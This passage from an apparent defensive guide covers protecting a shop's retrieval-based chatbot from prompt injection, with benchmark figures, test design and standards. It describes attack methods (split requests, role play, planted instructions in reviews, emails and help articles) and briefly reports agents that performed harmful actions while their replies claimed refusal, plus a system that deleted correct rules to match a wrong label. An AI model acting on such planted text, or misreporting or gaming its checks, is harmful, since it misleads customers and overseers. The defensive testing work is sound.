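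Wei and colleagues' own system searches again for evidence about each candidate answer, leaving out the documents that produced the candidates. It also uses information from the model's training. With five false documents per question, attacks succeeded 5% of the time. The system answered 77% of the questions correctly in that test, but the same model answered 81% correctly without any documents. The questions tested general knowledge. A model's training data contains little or nothing about a small shop's returns policy, so the system will probably protect the shop less.

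In *Logic Hijacking of RAG* (2026), a single carefully written document still defeated separate answering in 20% to 43% of cases, depending on the question set. *InceptionRAG* (2026) found that separate answering also markedly reduced accuracy on honest questions that require facts from several passages. For example, whether a kettle works on the hob a customer bought last year depends on both product pages.

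Asking several models to vote doesn't give the same protection if they all read the same passages. In *TriShieldRAG*, Mohanty, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave the same five passages to models from Anthropic, Mistral and Meta and measured how often the panel returned the attacker's answer.

| Hostile passages out of five | Attack success rate | Average agreement, from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.94 |
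| 1 | 13% | 0.92 |
| 2 | 42% | 0.90 |
| 3 | 60% | 0.84 |
| 4 | 81% | 0.84 |
| 5 | 99% | 0.96 |

The panel of models agreed most when every passage was hostile and almost every answer was wrong. Its agreement mainly showed that the passages were consistent with one another. The panel needed up to six model calls per question. On 11 of 100 questions with no hostile text, the models worded the same fact differently, and the system treated this as disagreement and discarded a genuine document.

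### Why most alarms are false

As in the second model's approval queue, most alarms are false when attacks are rare, even if the detector is good. Suppose 100 of the shop's 100,000 conversations are attacks, and its detector catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless conversations | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
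| Total | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

Only about 8% of the alarms (90 of 1,089) are real. Catching every attack would raise that share to 9%. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would raise it to 47%, as *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) calculates from the same figures. For this reason, *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) compares injection detectors by how many attacks they catch when they flag 1% of harmless text.

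Published detectors have the same problem. In *PIDS-Bench* (2026), 89% of one detector's alarms were real when one input in ten was an injection, but only 7% were real when one in a thousand was. The type of harmless traffic also matters. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) examined a detector when 2% of cases were attacks. About 12% of its alarms were real when the other cases were ordinary, but only 4% when they were deliberately difficult. The shop should measure false alarms on its own conversations, including those from a bad week, such as the one after a product recall, when hundreds of honest customers may demand refunds as insistently as a fraudster would.

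If the shop blocks every flagged conversation, it turns away 11 honest customers for each attacker. If each attacker wants a £40 voucher and every attack would have worked, blocking saves money only if turning away an honest customer costs the shop less than about £3.60. If only one attack in 20 would have worked, the limit falls to 18p. Removing one doubtful sentence inconveniences the customer much less than ending the conversation, so the shop can do that on weaker evidence. It can also block a reply automatically when a price differs from the record or a link isn't on the list, because such a reply shouldn't go out whether or not anyone attacked.

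At 1,000 conversations a day, the shop would get about 11 alarms daily, of which one on average would be real. An employee who spends three minutes reviewing each alarm would need about half an hour a day. With the same detector, a bank that handles 100,000 conversations a day would need 54 hours of staff time daily.

Limiting the detector to the riskiest replies helps both of them. Suppose 2,000 of the 100,000 conversations involve a refund or payment, and these include 80 of the 100 attacks. The detector then raises 72 real alarms and 19 false ones, so 79% are real, but it no longer checks for the other 20 attacks. Running a second detector with the same error rates on the 1,089 alarms from all 100,000 conversations would do even better if its mistakes were independent of the first one's, leaving 81 real alarms and about 10 false ones. But two models that read the same hostile text may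 well make the same mistake.

Reading a random sample of the conversations that raised no alarm is a poor way to find attacks. A sample of 500 has about a 5% chance of including any of the 10 attacks that the detector missed. Random samples are still useful for measuring ordinary mistakes.

Counting across conversations works better for detecting an injection that affects many customers. A single reply with an unfamiliar phone number may look harmless, but if 16 replies in a day contain the same new number, the shop should investigate immediately. The shop can also watch for a document that suddenly contributes to many more answers than usual, or a link that is repeatedly removed because it isn't on the allowed list.

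### Finding everyone who got a bad answer

Suppose those 16 replies gave customers a scammer's number as the shop's helpline, and the number came from a help article that someone had altered. The shop should first stop the assistant from giving out phone numbers and remove the article from retrieval, keeping a copy as evidence. It can then use its logs to find out how far the false number spread. For each reply, the log should contain:

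- the model's exact input, with the identity and version of every retrieved document;
- the versions of the model, the system prompt and the checks;
- the draft, the result of each check and the text that went out;
- who received it and when, including anyone who was emailed a transcript.

Recording each step separately also shows which protections work. Mohanty and colleagues built three layers of defence that together cut attack success from 79% to 1%. Their step-by-step record showed that one rule in the first layer accounted for nearly all of the improvement. When attackers formatted their documents differently, all 500 documents got past that layer, and the full system did slightly worse than no defence.

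Staff should search the log for both the false number and the altered article. The first search finds replies that contain the number exactly, but it may miss one that spells out the digits. The second finds every conversation in which the model read the article, perhaps 400, although most of those replies may be fine. The shop can write to the 16 customers at once and then read the other 384 conversations, because waiting for a complete list would give the scammer more time.

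The message should go to the contact details on file. It should identify the false number, give the right one and explain what anyone who has already called should do, such as contact their bank. Customers have good reason to suspect a message like this, so the shop should post the same notice on its website.

### Withdrawing published text

A false review summary is harder to trace because the shop may not know who read it. Staff should restore the last good version or show no summary. If they generate a new summary before removing the hostile review, the same error may return.

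The order records give a partial list of the customers affected. The shop can write to everyone who bought the kettle while the false summary was on the page and offer a free return. Some of them never read the summary, but a few unnecessary emails do little harm. A dated correction on the product page can reach people who are still deciding whether to buy.

The shop also has to look for copies of the summary, which may have gone into a marketing email, a price comparison site or a search engine's stored version of the page. The shop can replace its own copies and ask other companies to update theirs, but it can't recall an email.

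### Keeping false text from coming back

Deleting a document may leave its content elsewhere in the system. The building-rules assistant in He's tests used LightRAG, software that writes short descriptions of the things its documents mention and how they are related. He added a genuine 2026 amendment to the collection but left it off the approved register. The filter kept the amendment's text from the model, but its distinctive wording still got through on 14 of 16 questions because LightRAG had copied it into the descriptions, which had no record of where they came from.

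False text can also survive in summaries, descriptions, stored answers and memories after staff withdraw the document it came from. The shop should therefore label each of these items with its source documents, so that the software can delete or rebuild everything derived from a withdrawn document. If the labels are missing, the shop may have to rebuild the whole collection from sources it trusts.

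The assistant's own output can make a false claim look better supported than it is. Suppose a false capacity of 2 litres gets from a review into the published summary, and from there into a note on a customer's file. If a search then retrieves all three, the false figure appears in three of the five texts, which is enough to pass the shop's rule. The shop should keep generated text out of the collection that the assistant searches, or at least count a text and everything derived from it as one source.

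Corrupted answers can also affect later versions of the system if the shop uses old conversations to improve its prompts. Wahi describes an automated system that deleted correct compliance rules to make its results match one wrong label among the test answers. Staff should remove the affected conversations from the set used for improvement, and restore an earlier prompt if those conversations have already influenced the current one.

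After the clean-up, someone should ask the assistant for the helpline number in several ways and search the logged inputs for the scammer's number. If it turns up, another copy is still in the system.

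## Testing the system and giving others evidence

Asking the assistant for the helpline number shows whether the shop has fixed one known fault, but not how often the assistant would fall for an attack that nobody at the shop has seen. To estimate that, someone has to attack the system many times and count the successes. Business customers, insurers and courts may later ask to see the count.

### One hundred dishonest messages

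*Language Model Agents Under Attack*, which Jingyu Zhang published in December 2025, covers a situation close to the shop's chat window. Zhang prepared 100 scripted messages in which a customer tries to get something the company doesn't owe. The messages cover ten kinds of customer service and five techniques.

Zhang sent every script to five models and kept only the first reply. Two models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, scored each reply from 0 to 5 according to how far it complied. A score of 4 or 5 counted as a successful attack. The rates for eight of the ten services were:

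| Kind of service | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Airline support | 56% |
| Hotel front desk | 28% |
| Bank, car dealer, shopping hotline | 13–17% |
| Housing, healthcare portal, second-hand marketplace | 2–6% |

The models differed widely too. These rates come from a statistical model that allows for differences between the services and between the two judges:

| Model | Attack success rate | 95% interval |
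|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 26.5% | 20.9–31.7% |
| GPT-5 | 22.5% | 16.1–26.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.0% | 10.2–19.0% |
| GPT-4o | 8.5% | 5.7–12.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 6.5% | 3.9–10.7% |

GPT-5 did worse than the older GPT-4o, so upgrading the model may not make a shop's assistant safer. Developers have since replaced all five models.

Splitting a forbidden request into harmless-looking parts and getting the agent to combine them worked most often, 26.2% of the time. Adding pressure or constraints at the end of a message worked 19.3% of the time, and role play and disguised wording each worked 12.3% of the time. Open attempts to override the agent's instructions worked least often, 10.2% of the time, although people testing a chatbot for the first time often start with them.

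The ranking of services is weaker evidence than it looks because there were only ten scripts per service on average. The airline's 56% may reflect how Zhang worded its scripts, or the imaginary airline's policy. The intervals for the models are probably too narrow, because the calculation counts two judges' scores for the same reply as separate evidence.

Both judges were also among the models tested. They ranked the techniques in the same order, but both could be wrong. Zhang recommends comparing such scores with a small set that people have checked.

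The test also stops after one reply, while a real customer can keep arguing. The agents had no tools, so a "success" was a reply that went along with the customer. In a shop where code decides refunds, some of those replies would promise refunds that are never issued.

### Tests with tools and longer conversations

The tests by Hashemi Rad and colleagues are more like a real dispute because their simulated customers persist over several turns and their agents can issue credits.

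Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, built working imitations of more than 50 services, including Gmail, PayPal and Slack. Their benchmark, DTap-Bench, has 6,682 tasks in 14 fields, including customer service. Of these, 3,876 are attacks, and a separate set of ordinary tasks measures whether the agent is still useful. The attackers include dishonest users and strangers who plant text for the agent to read.

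A program checks whether each attack succeeded by inspecting the imitation service, for example to see whether a payment went out. Agents built with OpenAI's and Google's toolkits often carried out a harmful action and then refused it in their reply, so a tester who read only the replies would have counted those attacks as failures.

Attacks by users succeeded most often against the OpenClaw agent running DeepSeek-V4-Pro (59.6%), and attacks by third parties succeeded most often against agents built with Google's toolkit (55.7%). Attacks succeeded in about a quarter of cases even against Claude Code, the most resistant agent.

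A shop can't treat those figures as the chance that a dishonest customer will succeed. They cover all 14 fields, and agents resisted better in payments, shopping and travel booking than in email and calendars. Zhaorun Chen and colleagues also refined each attack against a stand-in agent before using it on the other agents, so the attacks are stronger than a typical customer's but weaker than attacks adapted to the agent under test.

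### A test for one shop

No public benchmark contains the kitchenware shop's system prompt, returns policy or refund code, and the injection figures that developers publish for their models don't cover them either. The shop has to test its own application:

1. List the harmful outputs, with a condition for each that someone can check.
2. Copy the whole application, including its documents, filters, tools and caps, and fill the copy with invented customers and money.
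3. Write attacks for every channel on the map, both from customers and from strangers.
4. Give the attackers a fixed number of attempts at each task, and let them revise an attack after each failure.
5. Run honest conversations through the same copy.
6. Have people check the scoring.
7. Repeat the test after every change that could affect the result.

Defining a successful attack first prevents arguments later. "The model ignored its instructions" is a poor definition, because a rhyming answer about kettles would meet it without harming the shop, while a polite and relevant answer might contain a false payment link.

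| Attack | It succeeds if | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| A customer argues for an unearned voucher | The system issues a voucher, or the reply promises one | Code searches the records, and a person or model reads the reply |
| An email contains a false payment link | The reply repeats the link as genuine | Code finds the link, and a person or model rules out warnings |
| A review contains an instruction to hide complaints | The summary omits the leaking lid | A person or model compares it with the complaints |
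| A courier's note contains an instruction to refuse refunds | The agent denies a refund that is due | Code compares the decision with the policy |

If the shop's refund code stops an attack that fooled the model, the attack has failed, but testers should still record how far it got. If a hundred attacks all reach the refund cap before failing, the shop is relying on the cap alone.

Tests need to include attacks that change only the answer, even if the agent can also move money. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use websites, separates attacks that try to produce a false answer from those that try to change something in the application. With adaptation, attacks on the answer succeeded on 40.6% of tasks against Sonnet 5, and attacks on the application succeeded on 7.9%. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 81.4% and 28.5%. A test limited to unauthorised actions would have made both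 agents look far safer than they were.

The shop should use human attackers as well as a program, and record what the attackers knew about the system. Someone who has read the system prompt has an advantage over a customer, though a customer may be able to extract the prompt first. The shop should also keep some attacks secret from the developers, who might otherwise write a prompt that blocks little more than the wording used in the test.

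### Checking the judge

Code can check whether a voucher exists, but a person or another model has to judge whether a summary is fair. If a model does the judging and attacks rarely succeed, even a low error rate can make the measured attack success rate unreliable.

Suppose 10 of 1,000 attacks really succeed. The judge recognises 80% of successes but also counts 1% of failures as successes. It will report 8 real successes and about 10 false ones, so the shop will see a rate of 1.8% instead of 1%. If people have measured the judge's errors, the shop can correct the result:

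true rate = (reported rate − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

Here *s* is the share of real successes that the judge labels as successes, and *f* is the share of failures that it wrongly labels as successes. In the example, (0.018 − 0.01) / (0.80 − 0.01) is about 0.01, or 1%.

Staff should read every success the judge reports, which takes little time when there are few. Missed successes are harder to find. If the judge reports 10 successes and 990 failures, and staff read a random 200 of the failures without finding a mistake, as many as 13 successes could still be hidden among the rest, more than the judge found. Reading the most suspicious failures may uncover more missed successes, but this calculation requires a random sample.

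### Three hundred failed attacks

Suppose the attackers make 300 independent attempts and all of them fail. If each attempt has a chance *p* of succeeding, the probability of that result is

(1 − *p*)^300

When *p* is 1%, the shop would see 300 failed attacks in a row in about one in 20 such tests (5%). At the usual 95% confidence level, the result therefore rules out attack success rates above about 1%, but not lower ones. When no attack succeeds, dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives a quick estimate of this upper limit.

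| Attempts | Successes | Observed rate | Highest rate still plausible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 0% | 14% |
| 300 | 0 | 0% | 1.0% |
| 300 | 1 | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| 300 | 3 | 1.0% | 2.6% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0% | 0.1% |

A 1% rate is low only for an attacker who gives up quickly. The chance that at least one of *k* independent attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

At 1%, ten attempts give the attacker a 10% chance and 100 attempts give a 63% chance.

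A very small experiment in *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* (2026) shows how an attack that fails once can succeed when repeated. A message designed to extract sensitive information from a group of agents failed in all five trials. When the researchers repeated the same message up to 15 times per trial, it worked in three trials out of five. A success rate of 6% per attempt would explain both results. At that rate, five single attempts would all fail 73% of the time, but a run of 15 would succeed at least once 60% of the time.

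### Why the attempts are not independent

These formulas assume independent attempts, but some tasks are much easier to attack than others. An average attack success rate of 1% could mean that attacks succeed once in 100 attempts on every task, or that they succeed every time on one task in 100. In the second case, repeated attempts on the other tasks will fail, but an attacker who finds the vulnerable task will succeed every time, as will anyone who copies the attack from social media.

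Attackers also learn from their failures. *BrowseSafe++* measured this on 1,024 tasks, first with the original injections and then with up to 64 attempts per task. The third column below applies the formula for independent attempts to the original success rate.

| Agent's model | Original injections | 64 attempts, if independent | Up to 64 attempts, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 73% | 31% |
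| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 27% | 65% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 32% | 79% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 32% | 95% |

The formula greatly overestimates the figure for Sonnet 5, probably because many tasks resisted every version of the attack. It greatly underestimates the figure for the other three because the attackers improved their injections as they went. GPT-5.5 had the lowest attack success rate of all seven agents at the start, yet attackers who could adapt succeeded against it on twice as many tasks as against Sonnet 5. A company that compared the two using fixed attacks would have picked the one more vulnerable to adaptive attackers.

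Repeating a few scripts many times also adds less evidence than the total suggests. Ten scripts run 30 times each make 300 attempts. But if each script either always works or never does, the testers have really made ten attempts, and ten failures are compatible with a success rate of 26%. Survey statisticians use a correction that can serve as a rough guide:

effective attempts = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

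- *n* is the total number of attempts.
- *m* is the number of times the testers run each script.
- *ρ* (rho) measures how alike the results for one script are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than results for different scripts, and 1 if they are always the same.

Even if *ρ* is only 0.1, the 300 attempts give only as much information as about 77 independent ones, and the highest plausible rate rises from 1% to about 4%. If every attack fails, the testers can't estimate *ρ* from the results, so they should spend their time on new scripts rather than more repeats.

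The shop needs to state these conditions whenever it reports a result. In an invented example, two people and an attack program have up to 50 attempts at each of 60 tasks, stopping when they succeed. They can see the replies but not the system prompt. They succeed on 6 tasks, or 10%, with a 95% interval from about 4% to 21%. A salesperson could truthfully say of the same test that the chatbot resisted 99.8% of attempts.

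### Honest customers and later versions

A chatbot that refuses every request will pass any test that contains only attacks. Suppose a stricter system prompt cuts the success rate of voucher attacks from 2% to 0.5%, but also cuts the share of honest customers who get the right result from 90% to 82%. With 200 attempts a month, the change prevents three unearned vouchers, worth £120 in total. With 1,000 conversations a day, it also fails about 2,400 more honest customers a month. If each of them takes up £4 of staff time, the shop spends £9,600 a month to save £120.

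The test conversations with honest customers should include difficult ones. Some customers are furious, some have lost access to their email, and some write "ignore my last message" because they typed the wrong order number. If a test uses only calm customers with simple questions, a strict filter will look harmless even if it blocks legitimate messages like these.

After a change to the model, prompt, documents, tools or permissions, testers should rerun the old attacks to see whether a repaired fault has returned. They also need to let the attackers adapt to the new version, because a change can create a weakness that the old attacks don't exploit.

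A smaller test can run every night in case the model's supplier changes something without warning. If the attackers' success rate jumped from 1% to 10%, at least one of 50 independent attacks would almost certainly succeed. A rise to 2% is much harder to notice, because at least one attack would succeed on 64% of nights instead of 40%. Staff would need to compare results over several weeks to detect it.

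### Standards and the EU AI Act

The shop may buy its chatbot from a supplier that offers a certificate instead of test results, or it may have to reassure its own business customer. Outside evidence could come from a standard by ETSI, a European standards body, or a list by OWASP, a nonprofit that catalogues software security risks. A supplier might also cite the EU AI Act, a private certificate called AIUC-1, or an insurance policy.

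| Evidence | Does anyone test the outputs? | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| ETSI's standard | The operator must test the system | Which attacks to use, and what success rate is acceptable |
| OWASP's lists | No, they name risks and remedies | Whether a product resists any of them |
| EU AI Act | Not under the disclosure rules for ordinary chatbots | Whether the chatbot's answers are safe to rely on |
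| AIUC-1 | Yes, and auditors also inspect procedures | Whether the tests cover the shop's own set-up |
| Insurance | Only if the insurer asks for tests | Whether the policy covers losses from injection |

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) requires operators to test a system before deploying it. It recommends, but does not require, that they use independent testers and that developers repeat the security tests after a major update. The standard is based partly on NCSC guidelines, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*.

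The standard also recommends checking that outputs don't give users "unintended influence over the system", which is close to output integrity. But it sets no minimum number of attack attempts and no maximum success rate, so a supplier's statement that it follows the standard doesn't show whether the testers spent an afternoon or three months on the attacks.

In January 2026, ETSI (2026) announced another standard, for automated and continuing checks, arguing that one-off audits are no longer enough for systems that keep changing. This applies to the shop, where an employee can change a system prompt in minutes.

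OWASP's 2025 list of the ten main risks for language-model applications ranks prompt injection first. Testers can use the list to decide what to try. A supplier that says it "covers the OWASP Top 10" has told the shop which risks it considered, but the shop still needs to know how often attacks succeeded.

The EU AI Act currently requires little protection against injection for an ordinary shop's chatbot. Since 2 August 2026, providers have had to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. The year's postponements left this duty in place, according to the law firm Cooley and Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS. Providers of systems that generate text must also mark their output as artificial. Systems already on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to comply. Neither duty would prevent an injected instruction from making a chatbot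 give a customer a scammer's phone number.

Stricter rules will apply to uses that the Act classes as high-risk, such as screening job applications. Systems put to these uses will have to resist outsiders' attempts to alter their outputs, which would cover the hidden line in a candidate's CV. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI that falls under EU product safety laws, such as a safety component in a regulated product.

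Most systems already in use on those dates will be exempt from the rules unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A company that installs a CV-screening tool in 2027 may therefore have no duty under these rules for years. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) attributes the delay partly to difficulties with technical standards, so a supplier that now calls its product "AI Act compliant" may have had no finished standard to test it against.

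### Certification and insurance

The AIUC-1 standard comes closer to the evidence the shop needs. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) developed it for AI agents and reproduced the requirements in its *Response to Consultation*, sent to the international Financial Stability Board in July 2026. Outside experts must test an agent at least every three months for harmful and off-topic outputs, invented facts and unauthorised use of tools. The standard also calls for quarterly adversarial testing, including prompt injection.

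AIUC uses the example of an unauthorised refund to show how inspection and testing complement each other. Auditors inspect the logs, the limits on amounts and the settings that restrict the payment tool. A tester then tries to make the agent take actions it isn't allowed to. Testing can show whether a refund cap found during inspection works.

The requirements specify how often these tests must happen but don't set a maximum attack success rate. Buyers should therefore ask for both the certificate and the latest quarterly results, including the number of attempts, whether the attackers could adapt and which version they tested. *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* likewise treats the scheme's credibility as not yet established.

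AIUC also has an unusual number of roles. It writes the standard, runs the recurring technical tests and issues the certificates, while auditors it has accredited inspect the controls. It discloses that it profits when companies adopt outside assurance. It warns that a certificate shouldn't replace the buyer's own judgement, and that testing the underlying model can't show whether a particular deployment is under control. The shop still has to test a supplier's certified chatbot in combination with the shop's own prompt, documents and refund tool.

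The company argues for combining certification with insurance because insurers lose money when they misjudge a risk, so they have a reason to demand good tests. Its co-founder Rune Kvist told Fortune (2025) that independent bodies, not Toyota, carry out car crash tests. The comparison supports independent testing, but testing a language-model application is harder than crash-testing a car because the application may change every week and attackers can adapt their tactics after each attempt.

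In February 2026 AIUC announced what it called the first insurance policy for an AI agent, issued to the voice AI company ElevenLabs. According to TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026), it covers financial losses caused by hallucinations (false statements a model makes up) and data leaks. A voucher that a customer talks an agent into issuing may not count as either. A shop with a similar policy should ask whether it covers losses from injection, whether that includes customers' losses, and whether it protects the shop or only the supplier.

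ElevenLabs said that its platform went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories, an average of about 417 per category. The number of tests alone doesn't show how many attacks succeeded. If all 417 attacks in an average category had failed, and the attempts were independent, the result would rule out success rates above roughly 0.7% for that category.

A shop's existing insurance may not cover its chatbot. On the podcast Security & GRC Decoded, AIUC's staff discussed why insurers are beginning to exclude AI-related risks and why past losses are a poor guide to future ones. AIUC sells an alternative, so it has a reason to stress the gap, but the shop can find out whether it is covered by asking its insurer in writing. If insurers have little useful loss history, a low premium is weak evidence that an agent is safe.
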